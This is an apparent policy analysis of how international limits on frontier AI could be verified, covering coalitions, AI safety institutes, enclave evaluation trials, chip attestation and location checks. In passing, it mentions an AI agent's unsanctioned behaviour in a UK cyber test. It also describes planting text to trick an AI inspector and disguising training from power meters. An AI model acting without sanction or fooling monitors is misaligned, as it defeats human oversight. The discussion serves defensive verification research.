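In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement asking UN members to explore an international institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI systems reach certain capability levels. Leaders of the European Union and 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed it at its launch. The United States, China, Britain and France did not, and the text is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

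The statement calls on others to explore an institution but assigns nobody to build equipment. Its sponsors have considered widening the group. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body inside the UN modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea because of the UN label. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency will take it up (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so a coalition could offer its equipment to all three there.

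Outside experts have more practical ideas. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers to pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and make AI companies pass safety tests before selling in the members' combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Milton wants Britain to open talks among governments, AI companies and researchers, leading to joint verification experiments in 2027. Governments have so far preferred declarations. Canada, Norway, the Netherlands, Anthropic and OpenAI joined a French-led one in November 2026 (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Its signatories promise a shared format for information about AI risks and early warning of serious incidents, but the declaration is voluntary, and critics quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration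 but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* doubt that it will work.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a much more forceful plan. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement that took effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, and would punish dangerous AI research with sanctions and eventually complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence. Together, the signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish statement and all EU countries would meet the economic threshold but have less than a tenth of the world's population. Adding India would be enough to meet the population threshold.

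This coalition would put pressure on states to accept verification, but would take the verification system from elsewhere. The plan gives a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example. The members would also lose their neutrality by applying this pressure, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a country threatening it with an embargo as an impartial inspector.

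Even without sanctions, some states can claim neutrality more credibly than others. Norway, Finland, Canada and Germany are military allies of the United States, and Chinese officials may see little difference between Norwegian and American equipment. Kenya, South Africa or Singapore would be more convincing members, but if they joined only after the design was finished, they would be endorsing it without having had a say in it.

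### What the warhead trials found

Small coalitions have worked on verification without a treaty before. The best-known example is the UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007 and paired a nuclear-armed country with one that has no nuclear weapons. Working with VERTIC, a London-based nonprofit that specialises in verification, the two countries tried out procedures meant to let inspectors confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how it was made.

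In their main exercise, in 2009, the two countries swapped roles, with Norway playing an imaginary nuclear-armed state and British officials playing the visiting inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors followed the source through a mock dismantlement, using seals, cameras and radiation measurements, while their hosts controlled what they could see.

The partners also developed an information barrier, a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only whether the contents meet an agreed test. It works on the same principle as the sealed computing environment for AI checks. The partners found that a state without nuclear weapons could help design and test such methods without learning weapon secrets. They did not find a way to prove that the object in the container was a real warhead. AI verification has a similar problem, because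 a hash cannot show that the records cover all the work.

The United States and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, started a larger project, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, at the end of 2014. More than 25 countries have taken part, most of them without nuclear weapons. They divided the disarmament of a warhead into 14 steps, worked out how to monitor the central ones, and tested procedures in practical exercises. In 2017 the partners concluded that international monitoring of dismantlement should be possible, although hard technical problems remained.

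Russia and China attended early meetings as observers but did not stay involved. No government has yet used the partnership's methods to verify warhead dismantlement under a treaty. So a coalition can make technical progress and train people from many countries without bringing the main rivals closer to accepting the result.

Britain and Norway are now working together on AI as well. Their November 2026 agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, covers new AI hardware and the exchange of testing methods between the two countries' government bodies. The areas it lists do not include verification of international agreements.

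### Whether clubs widen

The plan to build first and widen later assumes that rivals eventually join. Two groups that control sensitive exports give different evidence.

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Control exports that could help make nuclear weapons | Control exports that could help make missiles |
| Founded | 1975 | 1987 |
| Founders | Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union | The G7 countries |
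| Russia | A member from the start, as the Soviet Union | Joined in 1995 |
| China | Joined in 2004 | Applied in 2004 but has not been admitted |

China took almost thirty years to join the nuclear group. By then it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted to trade in civilian nuclear technology, so membership suited it. The missile group turned down its application, largely because American officials objected to missile-related exports by Chinese companies. China has said it follows some of the missile group's rules anyway.

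The nuclear group also included the rival superpower, the Soviet Union, from the beginning, so the group's success is weak evidence for a coalition that leaves China out at the start. When China later joined, it had to accept far less than an AI verification coalition would require, because members promise to control their own exports but do not let one another's inspectors into their laboratories.

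Both groups admit members by consensus, so one country can keep another out. After China joined the nuclear group, it used this power to oppose India's membership. A new coalition could avoid this by stating in its founding agreement that any state accepting the same inspections can join without a vote. It could also publish its designs and offer China an observer's seat from the first meeting. These steps would help answer a Chinese commentator, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, who warned against letting AI governance become a "closed club" of technological powers.

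### Legitimacy and competence

A coalition has much less authority abroad than at home, where parliaments approve its budget and auditors examine its work. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, arguing that democracies undermine their standing as rule-makers when they write rules without involving others. It recommends a UN process on verifying advanced AI. This criticism applies less to the middle-power group, because its members already include African, Asian and Gulf states as well as Western democracies.

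Taiwan poses a further problem for the chip coalition. Beijing regards the island as part of China and would not accept an agreement that treated it as a separate state, but leaving Taiwan out would exclude the place that makes most of the world's AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that needs both the United States and China as members, acknowledges that Taiwan's position complicates the plan.

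The chip coalition ranks ahead of the middle powers on competence. It has the designers and factories, and the American government has some of the world's best hackers to attack its own prototypes. Middle powers can build devices that sit outside the chip, such as network taps, and provide sites for trials. They would need help from Nvidia or another chipmaker to build anything inside the chip. They have fewer people who know how a major intelligence service would attack the equipment, although Britain has some. Milton wants the UK's AI Security Institute and its National Cyber Security Centre to do this work together.

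## National AI safety institutes

Several governments already have national AI safety institutes whose staff could start work on verification. These public bodies test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Britain set one up around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI).

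The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. President Trump later told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing on verification uses an older name.

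### What the institutes already have

The best argument for the institutes is that AI companies already give them access to their models, which a new body would still have to earn. CAISI, the US centre, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models not yet available to the public. Companies often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings. Milton says that AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

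The institutes also work closely with security agencies. AISI can call on the National Cyber Security Centre, and the US centre convenes a task force of experts on AI and national security from across the government. Milton thinks early development can happen in public, but attacking the finished equipment takes people with experience of state-level hacking.

People who test AI models also know ways of fooling a checker that a hardware engineer might miss. For example, a power meter might be used to show whether a data centre is training a model or answering users' requests. IFP explains that training makes many chips work in step, which produces large coordinated peaks in power use, while answering requests usually draws less power, and more evenly. Nobody knows whether a meter could still distinguish the two if the operator tried to disguise one as the other, so Milton suggests that AISI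 try to create such a disguise.

Another idea is to use a trusted AI system as the inspector. It would read the inspected party's secret records, report only whether the party had kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. But the inspected party could plant text in the records that tricks the inspector into passing them. IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and the defenses against them. AI safety institutes already look for these tricks as part of their ordinary work.

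The institutes have much less experience with hardware than with testing models, so they would have to hire engineers or pay outside firms to splice taps into optical fibres and build tamper-evident enclosures. They would also need tighter security. UK AISI has published a report on an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of its own cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described recent security improvements and the work that remained. An institute that also held inspection records would be a more attractive target for foreign spies.

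### What the enclave trials showed

In 2024 AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source privacy software, on a trial of one of the hardest steps in verification, checking secret data without seeing it. Harack says the trial showed how two sides could inspect code and then run it on private data from several organisations, and that the approach could be applied at scale today.

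*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the original report by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, supports a narrower claim because neither side used confidential material. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's confidential models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's confidential tests.

The trial used confidential computing to create a secure enclave, which encrypts data in memory so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it. It went through four steps:

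1. Each side supplied a mock version of its model or test, with the right format but invented contents.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, and submitted it with rules on what could go in, what could come out and when it could run.
3. Staff on both sides read and approved the code, and could check the enclave's signed statement of the software it was running.
4. The real files travelled in encrypted form to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, where the code ran on an Nvidia H100 chip. The result went to the researcher, and the enclave shut down.

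With everyone on one call, one check took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly all the time agreeing on what to run. At that speed, 300 checks a day would need 140 hours of joint meetings daily, so rivals would have to approve the checking code once and reuse it.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the 2024 test missed its main goal, which was to protect two organisations' real secrets at once. The researcher could see the model's full design, and the test used only a small amount of computing. According to the report, the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might leak information.

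A second set of trials in 2026 hid the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the testers. Google DeepMind announced the trials in August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Google placed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights it keeps secret, in an enclave on its own cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with questions that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content.

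Google also wanted to keep some of its code hidden, but hidden code could copy the questions and send them out. The plan was to have software confirm that the hidden code used only an approved list of simple functions that cannot send data anywhere, without showing the testers how the code combined them. But Gemini relies on functions that Google wrote itself, and replacing them would have been too much work for this project. AVERI knowingly accepted that some code would not be inspected.

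The testers had to trust Google in other ways too. Google's services signed and verified the enclave's statement about its software, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system from its public source code to check that its hash matched. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud operator and the chipmaker do not collude against them, and here the cloud operator also owned the model. This arrangement may be good enough for a company and an evaluator on friendly terms, but a state that suspected Google of cheating would have much less reason to accept it.

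These trials correspond to the sealed environment at the end of Cankaya's scheme. They measured how a model behaved, but could not show whether customers were using the same model or what else the data centre was running. A verifier would still need a network tap and a record of hashes to establish that. The US centre has also begun research in this area, signing an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study private evaluation methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

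### A verification team inside AISI

Milton wants AISI to set up a verification team modelled on its existing red-teaming and alignment teams. The team would develop equipment itself, fund British groups, and represent Britain in technical talks with other countries.

AISI could begin before the team exists. Milton proposes that it first review pilots that others are already building, which would cost little and could lead to a public paper. It would then ask AI companies which verification projects they most want finished, and he says Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown interest. Next, it would give grants to nonprofits, companies and university groups, perhaps jointly with another British funding agency or philanthropists. Finally, it would host experiments in which governments and companies attack the equipment together.

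He models those experiments on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, but they had not ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. They ratified it in 1990. National scientific teams helped to settle a dispute over verification without an international secretariat, although a treaty already specified what to measure.

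Milton offers his own firm's pilot for AISI's first review, and the firm might later apply for the grants. This is a reason for AISI to look at several pilots and to separate the staff who review a device from those who fund its maker. It is only a weak reason to reject the plan, since any early programme would have to deal with the few firms in the field.

### An American consortium

IFP proposes a larger body, an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by the US centre and industry. IFP argues that no organisation is now responsible for having verification technology ready if governments suddenly need it. The consortium would decide which facts about AI work should be verifiable and by when. It would also give grants, keep the research on schedule, and tell American diplomats what could realistically be checked under an agreement.

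Prototype hardware is expensive, so the consortium would arrange shared testbeds using machines donated by AI and cloud companies. Engineers from companies, government and nonprofits could use them to build verification equipment, tamper with it and break it. The consortium would also offer small prizes for problems with a clear right answer. One might go to whoever could distinguish AI training from other computing using readings such as power and temperature, even when the operator was trying to hide the training.

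Another prize might reward faster zero-knowledge proofs, which can show, for example, that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else. These proofs are still far too slow for the largest models. IFP points to ZPrize, a series of industry-funded contests that paid out more than $4 million and made such proofs between 2.3 and 11.3 times faster on average, and up to 150 times faster in one category.

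The most original part of the proposal is a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements and to catch each other cheating. Teams from national institutes, AI companies or elsewhere would submit verification systems, and judges would choose the best. Each winning team would receive a cluster drawing less than one megawatt, enough for at most several hundred advanced chips, and run real AI work on it. The teams would then enter the mock agreements, which might allow a team to answer requests but not to train a new model, or forbid it to run a particular model. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and to teams that proved another team had broken one.

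Such a contest could measure how often a check recognises a violation when it examines one, which nobody knows for real checks. The sampling formula needs this number, and the 95% chance of catching a violation in the earlier example assumes that checks never miss a violation they examine. If skilled teams spent months trying to slip forbidden work past one another, the organisers could count how often they succeeded.

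IFP admits that the contest would not match an attack by a major intelligence service. It would probably also miss threats such as blackmailing an employee or secretly building a weakness into the hardware, so the judges would have to consider those on paper. Some rules may be impossible to check, and IFP gives the example of a rule that allows further training of a model only if the aim is to make it safer.

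The consortium would also coordinate a pilot data centre in which all the parts had to work together at a reasonable cost, while American intelligence agencies looked for ways around them. IFP expects this to take several attempts. IFP would keep the pilot separate from the high-security data centre it proposes for protecting models from theft, because verification equipment can give spies more places to attack.

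To avoid relying entirely on the consortium, IFP also asks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. Its precedent is Project Vela, which DARPA ran to monitor Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban. But Vela relied largely on satellites and distant seismic instruments, so the Soviet Union did not have to allow them on its territory.

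### Does the consortium need the government?

IFP considers running the consortium as a purely philanthropic project but prefers government involvement for three reasons. Government leadership may be the only way to get rival AI companies to cooperate closely, officials can say what an international agreement would need to verify, and their participation from the start would build confidence that the technology is viable.

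The point about companies is the most convincing. Competitors have little reason to give each other access to their hardware, and a philanthropist has no authority over them. The claim about officials assumes that the US government knows what it wants to verify, but it has not yet proposed any limit on AI that would need checking. The third reason depends on whose confidence matters. IFP concedes in a footnote that American involvement might make foreign governments trust the technology less. It would prefer to include other governments in the research, or at least let them see it, but thinks starting quickly probably matters more.

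Bringing in foreign participants later is defensible for research, since they can still examine a published design. It is riskier when the consortium is deciding what should be verifiable, because a Chinese or European government might not want to accept a decision made without it. A philanthropic consortium could invite foreign engineers from the beginning, but it would probably have to work without some of the companies' hardware.

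### Money and staff

The US has most of the leading AI companies, but its AI safety centre has a small fraction of the budget of Britain's AISI. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* put the US centre's budget at $15 million a year in October 2026, against nearly $90 million for AISI. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts it at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's.

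IFP wants Congress to give the centre at least 184 staff and $84 million a year, which is close to AISI's budget. It calls this a minimum for all the centre's work on rapid AI progress, not a budget for verification. It also cites a recommendation of $50–100 million from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank.

The £10 million project that Milton suggests would take about 15% of AISI's annual budget, but roughly all of the US centre's. The US centre could hardly lead a national consortium at its present size, so on capacity alone, Britain is the better place to start.

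### Access by permission

An institute's access to AI companies depends on the companies' consent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's tools. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for testing the most advanced models, but it is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published it.

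An institute can develop verification equipment with companies that volunteer their hardware, since those companies have a reason to help. Inspections under a treaty would require legal powers, because a party that could refuse a check would refuse any it expected to fail. Before an institute could run inspections, its parliament or Congress would have to give those powers to the institute or to a regulator it advised.

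Depending on companies' goodwill also risks capture, because an institute that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its next model. According to AP, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. This means a company is lobbying for the budget of the body that tests it, though the request may simply be sensible, since a stronger tester helps everyone. IFP's plan would bring the centre and the companies closer, with the centre's staff working inside AI companies and industry sharing control of the consortium.

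### Changing governments

The US centre shows how quickly an institute can become unstable. In April 2026 the government removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, and the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained about the removal in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that a Commerce Department official had taken over temporarily. By November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP.

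The centre's ties to the White House have also grown closer. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer there. Former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the connection could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. For verification, closeness to the president would help persuade companies to take part but make it harder to convince a foreign government that the results were honest.

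The centre's formal mandate is a bigger obstacle than its staff changes. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. Verification standards have to suit both sides, so the centre could not expect China to use standards that its own engineers dominated. The same tasks were already on its list in June 2025, so they did not come from the latest change of name.

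AISI has been steadier, but a new government could still change its priorities, since one minister can redirect a national institute. A treaty organisation has some protection from this because no single member controls it.

### No obvious partner in China

China has no equivalent of the US centre. Lee and Hedlin describe oversight there as divided among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning agency and others. These bodies have wide authority over technology companies, and have sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But some lack technical skill, and many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's models or inspect its records.

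An American or British institute looking for a Chinese partner would therefore find that separate institutions hold the authority and the expertise. It could build a prototype with Chinese researchers, as scientists do in other fields, but those researchers could not promise to install it. Lee and Hedlin think China should review its arrangements, as Washington is now doing with its own. Beijing could instead put one ministry in charge of verification and let it borrow specialists, which would be quicker than founding an institute.

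One great power probably would not let the other's agency check it, even if that agency had a partner. The US centre works with the intelligence agencies, and AISI's colleagues at the National Cyber Security Centre belong to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These connections would help an institute find weaknesses in a network tap, but they would also make Chinese officials wonder whether it had left one in. IFP's report would not reassure them, because alongside the consortium it recommends more spying on Chinese AI companies, tighter chip controls and a longer American lead.

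### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects national institutes, is already a partial remedy. IFP lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. IFP wants them to agree on risk guidelines and verification techniques with non-member countries that have similar institutes, including China. Lee and Hedlin's account suggests that finding the right Chinese body would be harder than IFP's proposal implies.

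The network could make the work less dependent on any one government. If the US government neglected its centre, engineers in London, Singapore or Seoul would still have the designs and know how to use them. Members could also test one another's equipment and agree on common standards, so that a device built in one country would work in the others. The Gemini trial is a small example of such cooperation. Singapore's government institute tested a foreign company's secret model without receiving it.

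But the network cannot compel a company in any member country to open its data centres, and most of its members are allies of the United States. Inviting China as a full member would partly answer the second objection, but it would make it somewhat harder for the present members to share sensitive tests. Inviting China only to a group on verification standards would interfere less with that sharing, because verification designs have to be open to both sides anyway.

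The network's members might contribute most in their own countries. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in other countries, whose governments can pass laws to admit inspectors, whatever Washington and Beijing think of each other's institutes. But the network does not include all of these countries. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, which is not a member.

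## Chipmakers and cloud providers

National institutes need the owner's permission to enter a data centre. Nvidia and a few competitors design the chips that train and run the leading AI models. Cloud providers run the data centres, employ the technicians and bill the customers. These firms also sell confidential computing to ordinary customers, so some of the cryptography that verification needs is already in commercial use.

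Even if a treaty secretariat or a government designed every device itself, it would still need chipmakers and cloud providers to install them. Only a chip's designer can add a feature to the chip, and someone with access to the building has to splice a tap into each fibre. Without these firms' help, verification could reach at most a few sites.

Nvidia has shown that a chipmaker can put pressure on its customers. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, young companies that rent out AI chips, to use its location-checking software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia's own blog had first described the software as "Opt-In". An American reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that if promising to use it helped them get chips, "by all means, we're going to do it." Nvidia has not explained how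 it will enforce the requirement, according to TechRadar, so the announcement does not yet show that the system works.

### What each kind of firm can supply

A chipmaker can build a unique signing key into each chip's circuits during manufacture to identify the chip. Attestation and location checks both depend on this key.

A cloud provider knows who rents its chips and for how long, which helps expose undeclared work. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose customers' invoices, the provider's own work and idle machines account for 6.9 million. The missing 300,000 hours equal more than 400 chips running all month, and an inspector could ask what they were used for.

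These records are least reliable for the work that matters most, which is the AI that Google, Microsoft and Amazon run for themselves in their own data centres. No outside customer receives an invoice for that work. A provider could record a training run as maintenance to hide it, and inspectors would need a power meter or a network tap to test the provider's account.

Cloud providers can also house equipment that others have built. They have the rack space, power, cooling and cable access, and could set aside a locked room for recomputation. This role requires the least trust in the provider, because the provider does not control the tap's design and engineers from both sides can watch a technician install it. The provider would need legal protection, since its contracts promise customers confidentiality.

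### Whose key signs the statement

Attestation relies on a pair of linked numbers. The private key makes signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them without being able to forge one. A typical scheme has five steps:

1. During manufacture, each chip gets its own private key, which stays inside it. The chipmaker signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
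2. When the chip starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads and stores them.
3. The checking party sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the hashes. Nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one, because the old answer would contain the wrong number.
5. The checking party confirms the signature with the public key, checks the chipmaker's certificate, and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

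The inspected party owns the chip but should be unable to read its private key. The checking party has only public information, so it must trust that the chipmaker kept no copies of the private keys, certified no fake chips and designed circuits that report software hashes truthfully. It must also trust the factory that made the chip and whoever compiled the list of approved software, often the chipmaker itself.

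Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia chips in an American data centre would have to rely on an American company subject to American courts. American inspectors checking Nvidia chips in China would have less reason to doubt the manufacturer, but the Chinese state could examine the chips for as long as it liked. If the chips came from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, the Americans would have to trust a Chinese company. Using one chipmaker to vouch for both sides therefore cannot remove both the doubts about the manufacturer and the worry about the host state's access to the chips.

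Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for verification inside the chip. They want researchers to find a way to check a finished chip's layout against its design by scanning it. They also propose open-source designs for the security components, which outsiders could examine before chipmakers adopted them. Another option is for each side to supply its own signing processor, as in the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that Aarne and Petrie describe.

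Even when the signature is honest, the hashes identify only the system software, and the inspected party could use approved software to run a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues therefore list a further research problem, which is to establish what code the chip is running, and where the model and data sit in its memory, even if the owner tries to disguise them.

### Inside the chip or outside it

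Devices attached outside the chip avoid some of these problems and create others.

| | Features inside the chip | Devices attached outside |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate | The chip's designer and manufacturer | The data-centre operator, plus hardware designers for the strongest versions |
| Time to reach installed hardware | Several years, mostly as owners replace old chips | Possibly months to develop, then installation at each site |
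| Resistance to a hostile state | The state may own the chip, and a serious flaw could mean replacing it | Both sides can examine the device, but guards must protect it and watch for other cables |
| Evidence | The closest view of what the chip ran | Traffic, power use and other outside measurements |

A growing market would shorten the wait for new chips. Suppose that production doubles every year and that, from a certain date, every new chip includes the feature. After n years, chips with the feature make up

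1 − (1/2)^n

of all the chips ever made. That is 75% after two years and about 88% after three, although designing the feature takes time before the first chip can ship. In a stock of ten million chips, the remaining eighth would still be more than a million machines. Nvidia's location software already has a gap of this kind. It works on three generations of chips, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) it offers cryptographic attestation only on the two newest.

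Devices outside the chip can cover old chips, and Baker and colleagues think some versions could compensate for insecure chips. But their strongest network taps would require new hardware next to the chip, so the manufacturers would again be involved. Sensors that measure power use would need a separate, trusted set of chips to analyse the readings. Neither is ready to resist a determined state, and Baker and colleagues expect both to remain vulnerable until researchers make substantial progress.

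The makers of commercial confidential computing also designed it to resist a different opponent. The usual customer, such as a bank, rents a machine and wants to keep its data from the cloud operator and other customers, so it wants the attestation to be true. Under a treaty, the owner of the data may want the attestation to be false. It may also own the machine, keep it for years and have an intelligence service to help. Few commercial customers would pay for protection against that opponent.

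### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing to verification equipment that a chipmaker has widely deployed. TecnoAndroid reports that an open-source program on the server reads technical data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses communication delays to check whether a chip is in an authorised place.

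No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server at a known site sends a chip a question and receives its signed reply t milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 150t kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China but not Malaysia or Thailand. A slow network can delay a nearby chip's reply, so a late reply is a reason to visit the site but not proof of smuggling. Nvidia says it will continue such visits.

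The US Congress is close to making location checks compulsory for exported chips. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose the mechanism, which might be location signals or periodic inventories at the buyer's site.

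Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department could prevent this by ordering inspections at short notice. The bill also covers only chips sent abroad, so it could not support a mutual agreement.

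### The H20 episode

China has already reacted to the possibility that American chips might send back information about their owners. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed to be weaker than Nvidia's leading ones so that it could be sold in China under American export limits. The regulator demanded an explanation of alleged "backdoors", hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control the chip. It cited calls in Washington for tracking features but published no technical evidence with the summons.

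Nvidia denied the accusation. In a statement a few days later, it also rejected American suggestions that exported chips should have a remote off-switch, saying its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding any tracking features, Vietnam Star reported.

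Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* reported in July 2026, citing the technology publication The Information, that Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20 and favoured domestic chips. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, nevertheless relied heavily on H20s to serve its users. The Trump administration later allowed some sales of the stronger H200, but Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling it to China by November 2026.

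The regulator may have suspected a real backdoor or wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, and the public evidence fits both explanations. Either way, Nvidia had little to offer except its word, because a customer cannot confirm that nothing is hidden in a finished chip with billions of transistors. Any chipmaker that builds verification features alone would have the same problem, which is a good reason to fund the chip-scanning research that Baker and colleagues recommend.

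The episode is weaker evidence of how China would respond to equipment under a mutual agreement. The tracking it faced in 2025 would have served American export controls and given China nothing in return. Under a mutual agreement, Chinese inspectors would also learn about American data centres, though Chinese officials might still reject Nvidia's equipment.

Nvidia can fairly say that an open-source location program is different from a secret backdoor, since the owner knows it is there and it cannot switch the chip off. But the Chinese warnings covered tracking too, and the new requirement will probably look to Beijing like the system it objected to. Baker and colleagues advise particular caution with tools that can enforce rules as well as check them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

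### Kimi K3 and data centres in third countries

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology official, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The accusation followed the launch of Kimi K3, a model close in performance to the best American ones (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot did not immediately respond. Kratsios's quoted comments do not establish that Moonshot rented the chips from a Thai cloud service, a common way for Chinese companies to get access to American chips.

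The Information gave a different account. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, Moonshot trained K3 by combining chips from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used different sites for different parts of the work.

A later report, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026), described financing documents seen by Bloomberg. They showed Moonshot agreeing in August 2026 to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang for about $65 million. Moonshot did respond to this report, disputing the documents and denying any business relationship with the servers' owner. The reported deal came after K3's launch, so it cannot explain how Moonshot trained the model.

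Outsiders cannot confirm the Thai allegation, but it matters for verification. If a Chinese developer rents American-designed chips in Thailand, a location check will show where the chips are but not who is renting them. The Thai cloud provider knows who is paying, and the developer knows what it is training. An agreement between the United States and China would miss this work unless it covered their companies' computing abroad, and even then Thailand would have to admit inspectors or verification equipment.

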